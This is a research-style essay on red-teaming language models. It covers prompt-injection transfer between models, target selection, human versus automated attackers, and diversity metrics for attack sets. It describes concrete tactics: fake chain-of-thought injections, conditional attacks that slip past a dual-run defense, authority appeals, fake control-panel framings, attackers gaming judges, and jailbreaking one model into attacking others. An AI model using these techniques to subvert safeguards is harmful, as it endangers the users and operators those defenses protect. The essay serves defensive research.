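Some of this asymmetry is plain arithmetic. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tried the same 630 injections on six models that were using copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon. An injection succeeded if the model clicked a planted button or link. Of the 80 that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1. Of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1, only 26.0% worked on GPT-5. But both percentages describe the same 71 injections, the ones that worked on both models. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of attacks that work on two models, then

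$$\frac{T(A\to B)}{T(B\to A)}=\frac{|A\cap B|/|A|}{|A\cap B|/|B|}=\frac{|B|}{|A|}$$

where $T(A\to B)$ is the share of the attacks in $A$ that also work on the second model. Whenever researchers try one fixed set of attacks on two models, transfer from the more robust model will be higher, even if the two models have nothing in common. The overlap itself is more informative. If the two models' failures had been unrelated, about 35 injections would have worked on both, so 71 is twice what chance would produce.

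In the contest, people wrote attacks for particular models, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. It is fairer to compare results on one receiving model at a time. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with at least 44% of those that had beaten Opus 4.5. Opus and Sonnet come from the same developer, which probably helped the attacks transfer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also found that related models had similar weaknesses in an earlier Gray Swan contest. Still, a difference that large is good evidence that testing attacks on a robust target selects stronger ones.

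It's much weaker evidence that those attacks exploit a different kind of weakness, since they could be better-executed versions of the same tricks. In that case, a defender that learns to resist the weak attacks may also get some protection against the strong ones, but it may get none if the strong ones work differently. The transfer results can't settle this, because nobody in the experiment trained a model on the attacks.

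The contest has other limits. The figures for Opus 4.5 are based on 44 attacks, so each has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so some attacks may have beaten several weaker models before they were used on Opus 4.5. Their later success on those weaker models would then be expected. Each rerun was a single try, and many attacks failed even against the model they had originally beaten.

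The setting was also unusual. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, but had only one turn to succeed. Most of the models had reasoning switched off, and the organizers asked for external filters to be off too. The result for Qwen3 VL is the most certain. None of the 276 attacks on it succeeded, so the true success rate is probably below about 1.1%, although near-copies among the attacks would make that bound less reliable.

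### Benchmark scores don't identify a robust target

A developer choosing a robust target may not be able to rely on benchmark scores. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's ASR per attempt with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a weak correlation that was not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.299). At that level of correlation, GPQA Diamond scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in ASR. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the contest doesn't rule out a strong relationship.

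Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on the test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. These results are consistent with the capability gap formula being least reliable when two developers have put different amounts of effort into safety training.

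A low ASR can also be misleading. In Korgul and colleagues' experiment, Llama 4 Maverick clicked on 17% of the injections, fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks. A model that often gets stuck will miss some attacks for the same reason it fails at ordinary tasks. Before relying on a target, a developer should check that it can complete the scenarios' tasks when nobody is attacking it.

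### Hard tests that became easy

Researchers who build tests of language understanding ran into the same problem years earlier. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) presents 113,000 questions that ask which of four endings best continues a description of a scene. A language model wrote up to 1,023 wrong endings for each description, and the researchers kept the most convincing ones through a procedure called adversarial filtering. They trained a group of classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones. In the rest of the data, they replaced the wrong endings that the classifiers easily spotted with ones that fooled them. Then they divided the data again and repeated the process. The language model's role was like that of an attacker trying to fool a target, the classifiers.

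The classifiers were weak and relied mostly on style, such as length and word choice. They still made the questions hard for the models of the time, which scored below 60%, while people scored 88%. Soon afterwards, Google's BERT scored over 86%.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why BERT scored so well. It still scored 74.8% when they showed it only the endings, without the description, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. BERT had largely learned to recognize machine-written text. The researchers then repeated the filtering with BERT itself as the classifier, but its accuracy on endings from the original language model never fell below about 75%. That model wrote such weak endings that even a much better filter couldn't produce a hard test. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

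Zellers and colleagues used the better writer and the better filter to make a replacement, HellaSwag, on which the largest BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. When they filtered one part of it with a BERT one size smaller, which had a third as many parameters, the test became noticeably easier, and the largest BERT scored 63%.

SWAG was also poor training material. A BERT trained on it scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%. This is partly because HellaSwag includes how-to articles and SWAG doesn't. But learning to spot one weak writer's style also does little to help a model spot a better writer's text, and a defender trained on one weak attacker's jailbreaks could easily have the same problem.

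### Old attacks can still be useful for training

An experiment that changed only the target gave a more encouraging result. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid people to write questions about a passage that would make a model answer wrongly. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. They then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each set and, for comparison, on 10,000 ordinary questions. The scores here are F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

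| RoBERTa's training questions | Score on test questions that beat RoBERTa | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 22.1 | 82.8 |
| Questions that beat BiDAF | 39.9 | 80.0 |
| Questions that beat BERT | 38.8 | 75.1 |
| Questions that beat RoBERTa | 41.0 | 72.1 |

Training on questions that people wrote against the weakest model, BiDAF, improved RoBERTa 94% as much as training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. The difference could be due to chance. The advantage of the stronger target was clearer when the researchers added the full set of ordinary training questions. RoBERTa then scored 42.4 on the hardest questions with the BiDAF set and 45.9 with the RoBERTa set, and the loss on ordinary questions disappeared.

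The BiDAF questions were meanwhile becoming less useful as a test. After training on all the sets together, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on them, close to the 78.5 of a randomly chosen crowdworker, but only 52.7 on the questions that had beaten RoBERTa. The same collection could therefore be nearly useless for evaluating a strong model and still be good for training one. A test is useful only if current models fail it, but training data can be useful even when the model already handles many of the examples, as long as learning from them improves its behavior on other, harder inputs.

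This result may not carry over to jailbreaks and injections, for three reasons. First, people wrote all the questions, so the writers were capable whichever model they targeted. In SWAG, the writer and the filter were both weak, and the training value was low. Second, the three targets in *Beat the AI* were fairly similar in how easily they were beaten. The workers beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions and RoBERTa with 44.0%, while the contest's most vulnerable model failed 17 times as often as its most robust one. Third, F1 is an average over questions, but an attacker needs only the few inputs that still work.

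A developer could run a simple experiment to test directly how much the choice of target matters for a given defender. One attacker would write all the attacks, and the developer would keep three sets of equal size, one that succeeded against a fragile target, one against a middling target and one against a robust target. The developer would then train a copy of the defender on each set and attack all three copies with a held-out attacker.

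### Which target to use

The best target is normally the newest version of the defender, with the system prompt, tools and reasoning setting that it will have in use. Every success there is a failure that the defender really has. (An attacker that is itself still in training may need easier targets first, which is a separate problem.)

The drawback of testing on the defender is the number of attempts it can take. At the contest's rates, one success takes about 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 against Opus 4.5. A developer can reduce the number of attempts on the defender by trying each attack on a cheap, fragile model first and sending on only those that succeed. If Korgul and colleagues had tried their injections on DeepSeek-R1 first, they would have needed 273 runs on GPT-5 instead of 630, and would still have found 71 of the 80 that worked.

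Screening on a cheap model loses the attacks that work on the defender but not on the cheap model. It would have discarded between 19% and 56% of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, depending on the model used for screening. It's worth testing a random sample of the rejected attacks on the defender to see how many working attacks the screening discards.

Sometimes the defender doesn't exist yet, so the developer has to test attacks on a stand-in. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, with ten replies to each prompt. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly and consistently on the first model, and if the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. The researchers measured similarity by whether the models' activations placed the same harmless prompts close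 together. They also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, which made the two more similar, and attacks on the imitator then transferred better.

This suggests using an earlier version of the defender, or a smaller model from the same family, as the stand-in. If that stand-in is much less robust than the finished defender will be, the developer should add a model from elsewhere that has resisted attacks well in tests.

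One target is rarely enough, because some of its failures are specific to a particular training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same data with a different random seed, and its score on the questions the original had failed rose from 5.9 to 26.7. They recommend collecting data against several models at once.

An attack that fails on a robust target may still be worth keeping. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defenses, notes that such attacks can easily get past models with weaker safety training. A developer who also maintains smaller models could use them on those models.

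### When to re-test and when to replace a collection

A developer should re-test stored attacks whenever the defender changes, whether through a new base model, another round of safety training or a different reasoning setting. Re-testing requires no further calls to the attacker, so it takes much less compute than collecting new attacks.

Trying each attack once isn't enough to tell whether it works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing a single re-test, but only a 3% chance of failing five in a row.

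More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counts 2% of failed attempts as successes, an attack that never works has an 18% chance of being counted as a success at least once in ten tries. Requiring two successes cuts this to under 2%, but it also discards about three-quarters of the attacks that work one time in ten. For injections, a program that checks whether the model took the harmful action is often better.

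There is no established cutoff for declaring a collection out of date, but the experiments give some guidance. Before any adversarial training, RoBERTa answered 37.7% of the BiDAF questions exactly right, so as many as 62% still worked on it. The true share is lower, because people's answers often failed to match exactly too. The good result in *Beat the AI* therefore comes from a collection in which a large share of the questions still worked, and it is weak evidence about a collection like the contest's, of which only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5.

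The baseline is the attacks' success rate when they are immediately rerun against the original target, which may be only 50% or 60%. A reasonable rule of thumb is to treat the collection as current while its success rate against the current defender is at least half the baseline, and as out of date once it falls below a tenth of the baseline. For a baseline of 60%, these cutoffs are 30% and 6%. Between them, the developer should add new attacks that beat the current defender. A random sample of 400 attacks is enough to measure a rate near 6% to within about 2 percentage points. The developer should also check each kind of scenario separately, since an overall rate of 30% could come entirely from email scenarios.

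These cutoffs make sense only for attacks the defender hasn't trained on, so the developer needs to set some attacks aside at the start or re-test the attacks on a version of the defender from before the training.

Gray Swan's attack collections show how quickly a test can become too easy. The organizers of the 2025 contest built a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks, and most of the 19 models they tested failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. According to TechFeed, a later benchmark replaced it because Claude models had almost stopped failing. The replacement has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Claude Opus 5 already fails only 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. Such a collection can still show whether a new version has lost old protections, but a developer training a model that strong needs attacks that currently beat it.

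## Comparing model-written attacks with those of skilled people

Developers can pay skilled people to write new attacks on a robust model. Each attack costs far more than one from an attacker model, so developers need to know whether people find failures that attacker models miss. Several teams have compared people with machines, and their results conflict.

Four comparisons from 2024 to 2026 alternately favored people and automated attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that people who attacked models over several turns of conversation had success rates 19% to 65% higher than a combination of automated attacks. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found that users of a public hacking site who automated their attacks had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.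 In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the participants in a contest together broke 100% of a set of scenarios, while an automated search broke 69%. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues announced that OpenAI's GPT-Red had succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

| Comparison | People | Machine | What counts as a success | Result for people | Result for machine |
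|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* | Skilled testers, several turns | Combination of automated attacks | A harmful request answered | 19–65% higher than the machine | |
| Mulla and colleagues | Users typing by hand, any number of attempts | Users running scripts, any number of attempts | One user solving one challenge | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Over 500 participants, pooled | One search of up to 800 queries per scenario | A scenario broken at least once | 100% | 69% |
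| Wallace and colleagues | Participants in a public contest | GPT-Red, with practice attempts on the target | A scenario broken, according to OpenAI | 13% | 84% |

The automated attackers in these comparisons have little in common. On the hacking site, they were mostly scripts that users wrote themselves. Nasr and colleagues used a language model that rewrote its earlier attempts, and OpenAI gave its attacker months of specialized training. The human attackers vary just as much, from lone amateurs to a pooled crowd of hundreds.

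### Human jailbreakers and scripts

The 2024 comparison varied both the attacker and the length of the exchange, because automated attacks of that period mostly sent a single prompt, while people could spread a request over a whole conversation. Part of the human advantage may have come from the conversation, which a program can also use. The testers also recovered hazardous biological knowledge, which automated attacks had not done, from a model whose developers had used "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove it. Models and attackers have both improved a great deal since then, so the percentages are out of date. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* also came with a public collection of the jailbreaks, including the testers' notes on which tactic they used and why. A developer can use notes like these to check which human tactics an attacker model never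 tries.

The hacking-site figures come from Crucible, where the security company Dreadnode sets puzzles that involve tricking a language model, for instance into revealing protected information. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, and only 1.97% of attempts succeeded. The figures in the table are much higher because they are the share of user-challenge pairs in which the user eventually solved the challenge, no matter how many attempts it took.

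Mulla and colleagues had to infer which sessions were automated. They labeled a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests and as manual if it had ten or fewer, and used a classifier and two language models to label the rest. The manual group therefore includes everyone who typed a few prompts and gave up, while the automated group includes the most persistent users on the site. The two language models differed on the harder cases, with one labeling 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

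Only 347 pairs, about 5% of the total, involved automation. The user also worked by hand in 187 of them. Users solved 76.9% of the challenges they attacked only with scripts and 63.1% of those where they mixed the two methods. They may have tried both methods on the challenges they found hardest, so the lower rate doesn't show that manual work made users less successful.

Automated attacks did better than manual ones on most individual challenges, so the users who automated weren't simply choosing easier ones. But people who can write a script are probably also better at attacking models, and the study couldn't separate their skill from the effect of the script. When people working by hand succeeded, they were often about five times faster. The data are decent evidence that a person gets further with a script than without one, but hardly any evidence about an attacker model working alone,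 since a person chose the approach in every case.

### A crowd against one attacker

Nasr and colleagues compared model-written and human attacks under more similar conditions. Their scenarios come from AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injections against agents that use tools such as email and Slack. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as they tested an attack. The winner received $8,000, and whoever found the shortest working attack on a challenge received $200.

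The automated attacker was an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of earlier attempts and repeatedly tries to improve on them. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a sample of these attempts, the target's responses and another model's scores from 1 to 10, then wrote new versions. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. People and the search attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defense. People collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 20.

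The crowd's perfect record comes largely from its size. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, a person who makes 20 attempts has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. A crowd of 25 equally skilled people who make 20 attempts each, or 500 in total, has a 99.996% chance.

Some of the contest's challenges were much harder than that. On one of them, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded. At a 0.2% success rate, one person would need about 1,150 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. Hardly anyone would make that many by hand, but a few hundred people can easily do so between them.

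The result is very different when the search is compared with individuals. In late 2025, one run of a generic search was about as good as one dedicated contestant. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, compared with 69% for the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. The gap between 75% and 69% is about two scenarios, and with only 29 scenarios the margin of error on the search's result is around 17 percentage points.

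Nasr and colleagues also found that people needed fewer queries than the search. But they count the crowd as successful if any participant broke the scenario within a given number of queries, and they seem to leave out everyone else's queries. If 200 people each make 50 queries, the target receives 10,000, over 12 times the search's limit. A developer who wants to match the crowd with automated search should at least run the search several times from different starting points. Three runs that each break 69% of scenarios would together break 97% if their failures were unrelated. The true figure would be lower, since some scenarios are harder than others for every run.

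Running one attacker model many times may still not match a large group of people. Suppose one person in 50 knows a trick that breaks a certain scenario immediately, and nobody else can break it at all. A randomly chosen person has a 2% chance of success whether they make one attempt or a thousand, but at least one of 500 people will almost certainly succeed. An attacker model is like a single person, because all its runs draw on the same training. If that training didn't include the trick, a thousand runs may never produce it.

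Success rates per attempt are also a poor measure of human skill. In a challenge set in Slack, 9.3% of people's submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, but 23.8% succeeded after the organizers added PromptGuard, a filter that screens text for injections. The filter is very unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. More likely, different people tried the two versions, or people used attacks on the second version that they already knew would work. The prize for short attacks also gave participants a reason to resubmit successful attacks with a few words removed.

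Attack success depended on the target model almost as much as on whether a crowd or a machine wrote the attacks. With no defense in place, the same automated search succeeded 100% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically after 13 queries, and 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, typically after 58.

### GPT-Red's 84% and the human 13%

OpenAI's result looks like a complete reversal of the one from nine months earlier. It comes from an internal copy of the Gray Swan contest described by Dziemian and colleagues. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues took environments from the contest and replaced the participant's attack in each with a new one written by a model.

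The public contest wasn't designed to measure how well people can attack GPT-5.1. It offered $40,000 in prizes. The platform hid the models' names, so participants couldn't study GPT-5.1 in particular. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main waves, which together lasted two weeks, and it received fewer attempts than any other model. When the contest ended, successes against every model were still accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so people had not run out of working attacks.

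It is also unclear how OpenAI arrived at 13%. The figure can't be the share of scenarios in which people broke GPT-5.1 in the public contest, because the lowest share for any model was 35%, for Claude Opus 4.5. It can't be the success rate per attempt either, because that was only 8.5% for the most vulnerable model.

The 13% figure is most likely the success rate of individual finished attacks. In the public contest, participants could practice freely before submitting an attack for a verdict, and 8,648 of the 67,634 submitted attacks succeeded. That is also 13%, although it covers all the models and the match may be a coincidence. GPT-5.5's results also support this reading, because it did about as well as people when it wrote one attack per scenario without trying it on the target.

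If this explanation is right, OpenAI compared one finished attack by a person with one that GPT-Red had refined through repeated attempts on the target. Against the whole crowd, GPT-Red's 84% would compare with something above 35%. GPT-Red could still be ahead, but by a factor of at most 2.4, not the 6.5 implied by the published figures. This assumes that OpenAI's copy had a similar mix of scenarios to the public contest. Wallace and colleagues describe the human data as attacks on function calling, in which a model uses software tools, while the public contest also covered coding and operating a computer through screenshots. People did best in the tool scenarios, where 4.8% of attempts succeeded, compared with 2.5% in coding.

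GPT-Red had several other advantages. It could write programs to generate and edit attacks, and it had trained against other models in the GPT-5 series. Its query tool could return the target's full sequence of actions, comments from judge models, and log-likelihoods, which measure the probability the target assigned to each piece of its output. An attacker with log-likelihoods can see that a harmful action is becoming more probable long before the target takes it. Contestants saw the agent's response and, if they asked, a verdict.

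Differences between the contest and OpenAI's copy of it may have made GPT-Red's task harder or easier, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give enough detail to tell which. The contest ran GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, and OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether its copy did too. The contest also usually required the model's reply to conceal the attack. For robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that triggered the harmful action also passed the checks on the reply. Without those checks, people's success rates against these models would have been two to four times as high. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether GPT-Red's attacks had to pass them, how many people and attempts the 13% is based on, or what GPT-Red's attempts cost.

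Access to the target accounts for part of the difference between 13% and 84%, and special training accounts for another part. In the paper, GPT-5.5 did much better once it could test its attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red tended to run more tests, but it also beat GPT-5.5 when both ran the same number.

The results are still good evidence that a specially trained model with access to the target can now write better single-turn injections than a typical contestant, at least when someone gives it the goal and the place to put the text. They are weak evidence about the best human experts, whom OpenAI didn't test separately. They also don't justify using a weak attacker, because GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, a considerably newer model than its target, and was therefore the more capable of the two. None of these comparisons includes an attacker model that is clearly weaker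 than its target.

### What people and machines each find

People still contribute mainly by deciding what to attack. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the agent leak a password, and a fixed place for its text, such as one email. It can't find an easier part of the system to attack, or a kind of failure that nobody thought to list. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red didn't cover. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that automated frameworks in general can't decide which flaws their users should test for, and that they handle only certain types of input.

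People who tested GPT-4o's speech mode found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. An attacker model given a list of forbidden outputs would not have been searching for this. Testers also need subject knowledge to recognize a dangerous answer before they can report it, so OpenAI recruits external testers with backgrounds in areas such as natural science, cybersecurity and regional politics.

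People also come up with new ways to frame an attack, though few of them do. Among the contest's successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found five families of near-identical texts that each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest family presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in that family, and three others each wrote one more family. Without those four people, the organizers might have missed some of the most widely applicable attacks. A developer who hires people to write attacks should therefore care more about finding a few very good ones than about the size of the group.

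Contestants were already using the basic idea behind the best-known attack credited to GPT-Red in late 2025, so it is a poor example of an attack that only machines find. In this "fake chain of thought" attack, the planted text imitates the model's private reasoning, so the model treats a conclusion it never reached as its own. Wallace and colleagues describe the attack as new when GPT-Red discovered it, and note that other researchers found it independently. Dziemian and colleagues found the same basic idea in 13,878 of the contestants' attempts, and its 4.3% success rate was the highest of the 27 strategies they identified.

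GPT-Red seems to have made the fake-reasoning attack reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's version succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. This isn't directly comparable with the 4.3% success rate, which covers every attempt on 13 models, including many by people with little experience. Still, GPT-Red can test dozens of wordings on one target and keep adjusting the best, which few people have the patience to do. Mulla and colleagues likewise found that automation did best on challenges that required systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on those that needed a creative idea.

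Machines can also work out the details of an unfamiliar defense quickly. Nasr and colleagues tested a defense that runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarize, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. Their search beat it 76% of the time without a description of the defense. With one, the search soon found conditional attacks, which tell the model to ignore the planted instruction if it is only summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%. People also made 69 successful attacks on this defense, so a person could have thought of conditional attacks too.

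Few kinds of attack are impossible for people to find. The clearest examples are the strings of characters that gradient-based searches such as GCG produce. Another kind exploits flaws in the judge, which machines are very good at finding because they adjust to whatever raises their score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning found that repeating a phrase many times made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score but only exploited a known habit of language models. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their final attacks by hand, and a developer who collects thousands of machine-written attacks should check at least a sample.

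A model may also find an attack before the public does, even if people could have found it eventually. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that helps the company find and fix real exploits against its browser agent before outsiders use them.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and of limited use for injections hidden in images, and that OpenAI will continue to rely on human testers for both. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention either weakness. The paper describes training in both areas and gives an example in which GPT-Red hid a malicious web address in a convincing coffee-shop receipt. GPT-Red can therefore produce such attacks, but one example doesn't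 contradict the report that it is weak at them overall.

The 84% is not evidence about conversations, because every attack in that contest had a single turn. The human lead in 2024 was in multi-turn jailbreaks, and no comparable experiment has shown that machines have closed it. Until one does, a chatbot developer should assume that a training set of model-written attacks is weakest in long conversations, and spend much of the budget for human testers there.

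People and models also work well together. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red closely follows a few examples or a general hint about strategy, so one new idea from a person can become thousands of varied attacks. A person can even jailbreak a capable model by hand, persuade it that attacking other models is good for safety, and then give it a list of strategies to try. For a developer with a weak attacker, this is probably the best use of expensive human time, because the person can supply a trick the model wouldn't have produced and the model can then try it in every scenario.

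### Conditions for a fair comparison

A developer who wants to know whether an attacker model can replace human testers has to compare them on the developer's own defender. The model and the testers need to attack the same version of the defender, with the same reasoning setting, filters and tools, and they need the same goals and rule for success. The rules differed in Nasr and colleagues' contest, where participants had to get the agent to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's, while the automated search had to achieve only the attacker's goal.

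Both sides also need the same information. If the attacker model gets log-likelihoods, people should get an equivalent, such as a meter showing how close an attack came to working. If people learn how a defense works, the model should get the same description. Neither side should reuse stored attacks. Wallace and colleagues reran the contest's human attacks on GPT-5.6, a model that no one in the contest had tried to break. The only apparent success was a grading error, while GPT-Red, writing new attacks for the same kind of scenario, succeeded just under 4% of the time.

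Practice attempts have to count toward each side's total number of attempts. The most informative result is a curve for each side showing the attack success rate within k attempts (ASR@k), since the two curves may cross. People might be ahead after ten attempts because they start with better ideas, and the model might overtake them after several hundred. A second curve should show success against cost, including wages and computing, because one human attempt can cost as much as hundreds of automated ones.

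The developer should then compare one person with one run of the attacker model, and a group of people with an equal number of runs. For example, five experts and five independent runs could each make up to 20 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The experts would make at most 10,000 attempts, which would take about 330 hours at two minutes each. The developer could then calculate the average result for one expert and for one run, and the pooled result for each group of five. If one run does as well as one expert but five runs do much worse than five experts, the model's attacks are too alike.

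With 100 scenarios, a success rate near 70% for a single attacker has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the test can detect a large gap between attackers but not one like the difference between 75% and 69%. Reliably separating those two rates would take nearly 900 scenarios for each attacker, or somewhat fewer if both attack the same ones.

The experts should have a record of breaking similar systems, and the developer should pay them for their time and for new attacks. Prizes for the shortest attack or the most successes encourage experts to repeat what works. Someone who doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote each attack should check the successful ones, because model-written attacks are more likely to have succeeded by exploiting the judge.

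Even a fair contest measures only how often each side's attacks succeed. To find out whose attacks make better training data, the developer can use the same experiment as for comparing targets, training one copy of the defender on the human attacks and another on the model-written ones. The held-out attackers should include people as well as a model.

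## Measuring how varied a set of attacks is

Some recent attackers succeed often but are about as repetitive as the one with the "invisible" questions. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared several attackers on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Climbing the Hill, a model trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded most often, in 84% of the scenarios, and over 99% of its successful attacks appealed to some authority.

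### Why attackers settle on a few tricks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning narrows an attacker's output. Once one kind of phrasing works reliably, each training update makes similar phrasings more likely and untried ones less likely, so the attacker soon stops making the attempts that could have revealed something new.

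Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model the attacker started as. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the ideal result of such training. The attacker writes a prompt $x$ with probability

$$p(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the starting model's probability of writing it, $r(x)$ is the average score that the judge gives the target's responses, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two prompts, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained attacker writes the better prompt 2.7 times as often. With $\beta=0.01$, it writes it about 22,000 times as often, so the other prompt practically disappears. The defender needs training on both, since an attack that works half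 the time is a serious failure.

Attackers that learn from their own successes can become less varied in the same way. PIMiner, another attacker in Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, keeps a library of seven strategies and shows its attacker model examples of them. About 80% of those examples come from two of the strategies.

### Five measures applied to four attacks

The simplest measures of variety compare words. BLEU, developed to grade machine translations, measures how many of a text's words and short phrases also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU computes this score for each attack, using all the other attacks as the reference texts, and averages the results. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) uses 1 − self-BLEU as a diversity score, so 0 means every attack repeats the wording of others and 1 means they share no wording.

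Other measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the average distance between pairs of attacks, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A developer can also group attacks with similar embeddings and count the groups.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, estimates how many completely different items a set is worth. For $n$ attacks, $K$ is the table of similarities between every pair, with ones on the diagonal. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

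$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

Take four attacks that form two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs:

$$\frac{K}{4}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The zeros contribute nothing, so the exponent is $\ln 2$ and the score is 2. Four identical attacks would score 1, and four unrelated ones would score 4.

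Now suppose someone rewrites one attack in each pair so that the two share no words but use the same trick. For example, one might cite a manager's approval and the other a boss's sign-off. If the embedding model gives each reworded pair a similarity of 0.7, the scores change as follows.

| Measure | Two identical pairs | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − self-BLEU | 0 | 1 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.67 | 0.77 |
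| Groups with similarity above 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 3.1 |
| Strategies used | 2 | 2 |

Rewording the attacks has raised every measure except the number of strategies, but a defender trained on the reworded attacks would see no new trick. Attackers exploit this when developers reward them for variety. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which attackers raised their diversity scores by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant prefixes. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could raise its score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized long attacks.

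Average distance also barely distinguishes a fairly varied set from an extremely varied one. A hundred attacks made up of ten groups of ten identical attacks, with nothing in common between groups, score 0.91, while a hundred unrelated attacks score 1. The Vendi scores for these sets are 10 and 100. But the Vendi score gives little weight to rare attacks. If 90 of 100 attacks are identical and the other ten are all different, the score is only 1.7, although the set contains 11 different attacks.

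An attack's embedding also reflects its subject as well as its tactic, so two prompts that ask for satirical articles about different crimes can be far apart even though they use the same tactic. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the part of each embedding that reflects the attack's goal, and Damianakis and Psounis hide the goal before computing embeddings.

Yun and colleagues found that a set of prompts could have a high average distance between them and still cover very few kinds of harm. Many were paraphrases of one question about how to find someone's home address. Their alternative measure, "categorical distance", is based on whether prompts belong to different harm categories. It measures variety of subject but not of tactic, so a set that used one tactic in every category would still score highly.

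### Counting strategies

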